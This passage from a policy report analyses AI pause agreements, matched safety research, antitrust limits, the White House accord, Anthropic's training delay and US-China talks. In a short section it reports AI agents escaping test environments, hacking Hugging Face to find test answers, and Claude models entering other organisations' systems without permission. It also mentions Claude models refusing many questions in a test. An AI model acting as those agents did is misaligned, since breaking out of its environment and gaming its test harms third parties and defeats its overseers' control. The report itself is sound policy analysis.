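A treaty could require the follower to prepare. Gan considers a pause in which both countries also commit to the same safety research, so that the follower's knowledge matches the leader's at every date. Inspectors verify this along with the pause. Under the first-finish rule, matched research lowers the risk with a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. Under the both-finish rule, by Gan's formulas, it lowers the risk with a 24-month pause from 79 to about 7 percent, if the follower keeps matching the leader after the pause ends.

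Matched research can also make a pause last longer. In the agreement game, mutual restraint carries a 10 percent risk. Gan applies the cut of about a third, which lowers the risk to 6.8 percent and raises each country's payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. They need a response window of only 5.4 months instead of 6.9, so the pause can hold until month 25.5 instead of 18.9. Some of this gain remains as long as monitoring costs rise by less than 27 percent.

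The new date deserves little weight because it depends on applying the simulated cut in proportion, which turns 0.7 percentage points into 3.2. Each point adds about two months to the pause, so a cut of 0.7 points would extend it by only about six weeks.

Gan also assumes that matched research makes only cooperation safer, because a follower that cheats goes back to its old safety programme. But the follower would keep what it had already learned. If the risks of a breakout and of a race also fell by 3.2 points, cheating would be more attractive than before. By the same formulas, the pause could then hold only until about month 17, which is sooner than it would end without matched research.

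The case for matched research is stronger if AI develops more slowly. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed instead of 18, a 36-month mutual pause leaves a 10.3 percent risk even under the first-finish rule, of which 8.9 percentage points come from the follower. Matched research lowers the total to 1.5 percent.

Inspectors would find this term harder to check than a halt. They can distinguish training a model from running it for customers, but Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that safety research is harder to tell from capability research. A country could present work on more capable systems as its half of the safety programme.

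### Whether a pause helps safety research

In these models, safety knowledge grows with every month of research, so a pause helps almost by assumption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a pause to help in reality too, because researchers would have more time to study each generation of AI models and to use them as research assistants. Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work. Governments also need time to pass laws and negotiate agreements, however capable the AI models are.

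The main objection to a pause is that safety research may depend on having stronger models. Methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. If nearly all progress in safety came from models that a pause withholds, researchers would learn little during the extra time.

Gan tests this objection on a single developer that pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute to safety. Without the pause, its chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Stronger models may triple the productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff period. Early findings may also lose half their value by then because they don't fully carry over to stronger models.

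| Productivity of safety research | Value of early findings | Best month to start the pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All kept | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All kept | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half lost | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting for stronger models helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early findings also lose value. Even then, it lowers the risk only from 30 to 27 percent. So in these cases, the objection affects when to pause much more than whether to. A developer can also wait too long, because late in the takeoff period its current model is already dangerous and new knowledge can prevent little later danger.

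The objection is stronger if research during the pause teaches almost nothing. In that extreme case, a 12-month pause at the start still lowers Gan's estimate of the risk by almost 5 points, because the developer restarts with more chips and spends less time at each dangerous level. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk. This result assumes that an advance is no more dangerous when it happens faster, which is doubtful. Gan cites a warning from the AI Futures Project that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends.

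### Companies under a common limit

The comparison is different for companies, because in Gan's model they all know the same amount about safety. Nobody knows how much pooling safety research would really add, but Gan's figures show what would happen if it doubled the rate at which each of three companies gained safety knowledge.

| | Usual rate of safety learning | Twice the usual rate |
|---|---|---|
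| Companies race | 75% | 44% |
| A common rule limits capability research | 6% | 3.5% |

The common rule achieves most of the reduction here. If the companies kept to their old speed, faster learning would lower the risk from 75 to 32 percent. Instead, they raise capability research from 50 to 95 percent of their compute, and the risk falls only to 44 percent. This is risk compensation, which Gan's model of two countries leaves out. The model here probably exaggerates the size of the response, because at 95 percent the companies have no compute left to serve customers, and it ignores the revenue they would lose.

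A limit on one country's companies works less well when a foreign rival is free to race. In Gan's model of two countries, the best common rule would slow the companies so much that the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. Putting 0.85 percent of their compute into capability research would be just enough to keep them ahead, but the chance of catastrophe would then be 72 percent under the first-finish rule, because the follower's less careful programme would have years in which it could cause one. The best constant share that keeps the lead is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent risk. Companies that want to slow down much further therefore need their government to reach an agreement with the other country.

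### Which agreement suits which developer

The table below sorts the options by safety spillover and by how fast developers copy capability. For countries, fast copying means the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. With slow copying, the follower is just as far behind but does most of its own research. For companies, fast copying means each company's findings reach the others almost at once.

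An M marks an entry that rests on a model, and an I marks an inference from the evidence.

| | Leading country | Following country | Commercial lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High spillover, fast copying** | A pause that includes shared safety research (M) | Pooling first (I), then a pause if it expects about half of control (M) | Pooling (I), since fast copying already slows the race (M) |
| **High spillover, slow copying** | Pooling of findings that add little capability (I); a long pause only if monitoring gets cheaper (M) | Pooling (I) | A common limit, with pooling as an addition (M) |
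| **Low spillover, fast copying** | A pause with matched safety research (M) | The same pause, if it expects about half of control (M) | Neither if copying is immediate (M); a common limit if it takes months (I) |
| **Low spillover, slow copying** | A pause, once monitoring is cheap enough (M) | The same pause, though it has more reason to cheat (I) | A common limit (M) |

If a follower can copy quickly, a leading country has more reason to favour a pause, because a follower that depends on copying slows down when the leader stops. The leader also gives up less by pooling safety research. If a safety method also improves capabilities, the follower would probably have picked it up within months anyway, whereas a self-reliant follower might have taken much longer to find it.

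Matched research can work even when spillover is low, because each country does the work on its own systems.

A leader that cannot get an agreement could try to make copying harder. Halving the rate of copying would let it pause alone about three months longer and lower the risk from 29 to 18 percent under the first-finish rule. But secrecy could also keep safety findings from the follower, which would matter a great deal if the follower's programme stayed dangerous after the leader finished.

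The follower's entries are the least secure, because they depend on an even split of control. If the leader would get 55 percent of control, the follower gains less from a pause and more from cheating, and the pause can hold only until month 10.8. At 60 percent, it fails after month 2.9. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find a pattern of behaviour in which the firm behind always races and only the firm ahead slows down. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also took more risks after falling behind.

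A pause alone offers a follower little except the promise of a safer world in which it stays behind. The follower can use shared safety research immediately, so a leader that wants a pause could offer its findings as part of the deal and release them in stages as inspectors confirm that the follower has paused.

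## What companies and governments have agreed so far

Companies and governments have compared tests, promised to check their own systems and arranged to keep talking. None of the main agreements that rival developers had reached by early December 2026 requires anyone to share safety research or limits what AI systems can do. The most concrete slowdown so far is one that Anthropic announced on its own.

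### Comparing tests and swapping information

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to work out which AI safety research matters most. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They took part as individuals, so the document they produced doesn't bind any company or government.

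The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) marks some topics as "areas of mutual interest", where developers would find it in their own interest to share results widely, even with competitors. One example is a threshold for unacceptable risk, such as the point at which a system can substantially help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others are certain verification methods, standards for managing risk and tests that measure it.

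This is a good way to find easy places to start, but it mostly picks out things that developers have reason to share without an agreement.

Governments have mostly exchanged testing methods. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders included the United States and Britain but not China. In an early exercise, several institutes tested the same openly available model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and compared their methods. In a similar exchange in July 2026, two allies, Britain and the United States, tested Kimi K3, a model from a rival country.

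The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It runs a fund for independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced that members had agreed to share information with each other voluntarily. Felstead found very few public details of how this works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the companies have shared.

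In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, according to reports both companies published that August. Anthropic learned, for example, that its Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in a test for made-up facts. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more things up. The companies shared access and results, but not their training methods or model weights.

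Some companies also publish their safety research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as part of a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Other companies can adopt a published safety method, and they have a reason to match good practice because a reputation for it attracts staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterward.

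That is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but it suggests a commercial reason to share safety research that the economic models of joint research leave out. Amodei also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

### What competition law allows

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. An agreement between AI companies to stop training stronger models could look like limiting output. Sharing safety research carries less legal risk, but companies could still get into legal trouble if they also shared commercially sensitive information.

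Competition law is also unclear, which may deter companies from cooperating even where a court would allow it. In 2024, the two American competition agencies withdrew their joint guidelines, which had recognised that customers can benefit when competitors work together. Anthropic asked the government that year for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law permits.

Joint research has some antitrust protection. Gan points to Justice Department guidance on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers certain joint ventures and work on common standards. The authorities judge these by a "rule of reason", weighing their actual effects on competition instead of condemning them outright. An agreement to do less research fits this law less easily than an agreement to do research together.

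A limit on capability research differs from an ordinary cartel, in which companies produce less so that they can charge more. In Gan's model, companies that spend less computing power on research have more left to serve customers. But better AI systems arrive later, and the model doesn't include prices, so it cannot show whether customers would gain overall. Gan therefore does not claim that an exemption from antitrust law would be harmless.

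The law makes developers' actions a less reliable guide to what they want. American companies may have shared tests but not agreed on limits because they prefer it that way, or because their lawyers would allow them only to share tests.

### The September calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that their AI systems had got out of test environments. In one case, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to their test. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

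On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with three proposals. Companies would admit independent evaluators and give them roughly the access that employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would together govern the pace of development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*, by Anderson Morris, reported that Amodei was not calling for a pause.

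Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver so that the leading companies could discuss joint limits on their pace. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours. Altman also said OpenAI would admit independent evaluators.

These endorsements are what we would expect from companies willing to slow down if the others do. But a company that planned to sign an agreement and then race would also endorse the idea, since it gives up almost nothing by doing so. A waiver would be informative because it would remove the legal excuse for not making a deal.

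### The White House accord

Seventeen days after the essay, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

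Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
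4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. This is their main joint commitment, and Gan cites a law firm's warning that even these meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Otherwise the accord leaves safety to each company. Its opening lines, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), make every company responsible for developing its own technology safely.

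The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, and companies do not have to publish what their auditors find. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor without its rivals knowing. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to make the checks law later.

The accord does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies adopted the first of Amodei's three proposals in a weaker form that does not require outside auditors to have the same access as employees. They left out the second, on the pace of development. Trump had rejected calls for a slowdown because he wants the United States to keep its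 lead over China.

In Gan's racing model, the accord does not slow the companies down, because each still gains as much as before by speeding up. The audits could still lower the danger by leading companies to do more safety research. If every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, even though the companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same amount of safety research, a common limit on capability research would bring the chance down to 4 percent.

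The 54 percent is Gan's estimate of what a fivefold increase in safety research might achieve. Gan does not model the audits themselves, and it is far from certain that they would cause such an increase. Audits may do more good by catching careless mistakes, such as a test environment with an open internet connection, but the model does not cover this benefit.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei addressed the pace of AI development again, this time with an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of their frontier models, let outsiders test them and admit evaluators. The government could block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones.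 This wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models improve their successors.

Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models. During the delay, it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

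The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic did not stop its research during the delay.

Waiting periods have a larger effect because they apply to each successive model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's median estimates for two earlier milestones, assuming the waiting period stays in force throughout the takeoff.

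| Wait before using a new model for capability research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | about 2 months | about 5 months | not estimated |

Researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait, which is usually only a little worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these waiting periods would add that much time.

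Amodei calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate. Anthropic may sell an older model for six more weeks while its researchers keep making discoveries they can use in the next one. The delay could therefore lose the company a good deal of business without giving the world much extra time.

Anthropic is also slowing down from a fast pace. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined the company's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

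Outsiders have little way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. In October, before it sold shares to the public, the company had already told investors that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. A false statement in that document could have had legal consequences, so the post argues that the company did delay something. The 14-day rule is harder to judge because safety research is exempt from the wait and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

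In November, OpenAI published figures showing how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling score shows progress. If every company published its scores, each could see roughly how fast the others were moving without anyone revealing their methods. This might support a restraint agreement, although someone would still have to check that the figures were accurate and complete.

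### Whether a slower race protects the leaders

Critics suspect that pacing would mainly benefit companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies because only large, established ones could afford to comply. The magazine also questions whether the evaluators are independent. Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

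In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to giving so much influence to the head of the company that is winning it. His objection is mainly to industry self-regulation, and stricter public regulation could answer it. The American Conservative would still object, because it expects regulation to favour the same companies.

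The critics are right that a common limit tends to keep companies in their current order. How much it would hurt newcomers depends on which companies it covers. Amodei wants rules for frontier companies, so a small start-up would not have to follow them until it came close to the leaders. That protects most small companies, but not one that hopes to overtake Anthropic.

The financial evidence on whether restraint is costly is mixed. Anthropic warned its investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Yet its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Some of that rise may have been unrelated to his essay, because an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day and funds that track them had to buy it. If restraint does benefit Anthropic, that would be a reason to have someone else set the limits and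 choose the evaluators, though it would not make restraint a bad policy.

### What the United States and China are discussing

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about China. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is far too short for the United States to do this alone. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown.

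ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about slowing down alone. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow so closely. Because Chinese companies learn so much from American models, holding back new American models for six months might hardly change the gap. The two views may both be right, since a country might keep its lead through a modest slowdown but not through the many years that Lifland has in mind.

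The United States and China set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the dialogue in much the same way, and the two sides scheduled the next exchange for November.

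The announced terms include no exchange of safety research and no limit on capabilities. The incident channel comes closest to sharing research. If one country reported that a model had escaped from a test, the other would need to know what had gone wrong before it could check its own models for the same weakness. A warning without those details could still help in a crisis, for example by making clear that a cyberattack came from a runaway system and not from the government. The agenda is close to the non-technical one that RAND recommended.

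Xi seems to want more than this. Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports that he told Trump the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, and work together to prevent misuse. A country that is behind has good reason to want an open exchange because it has more to learn. Trump has more reason to protect the American lead, and an exchange of views and a hotline don't require him to give any of it up.
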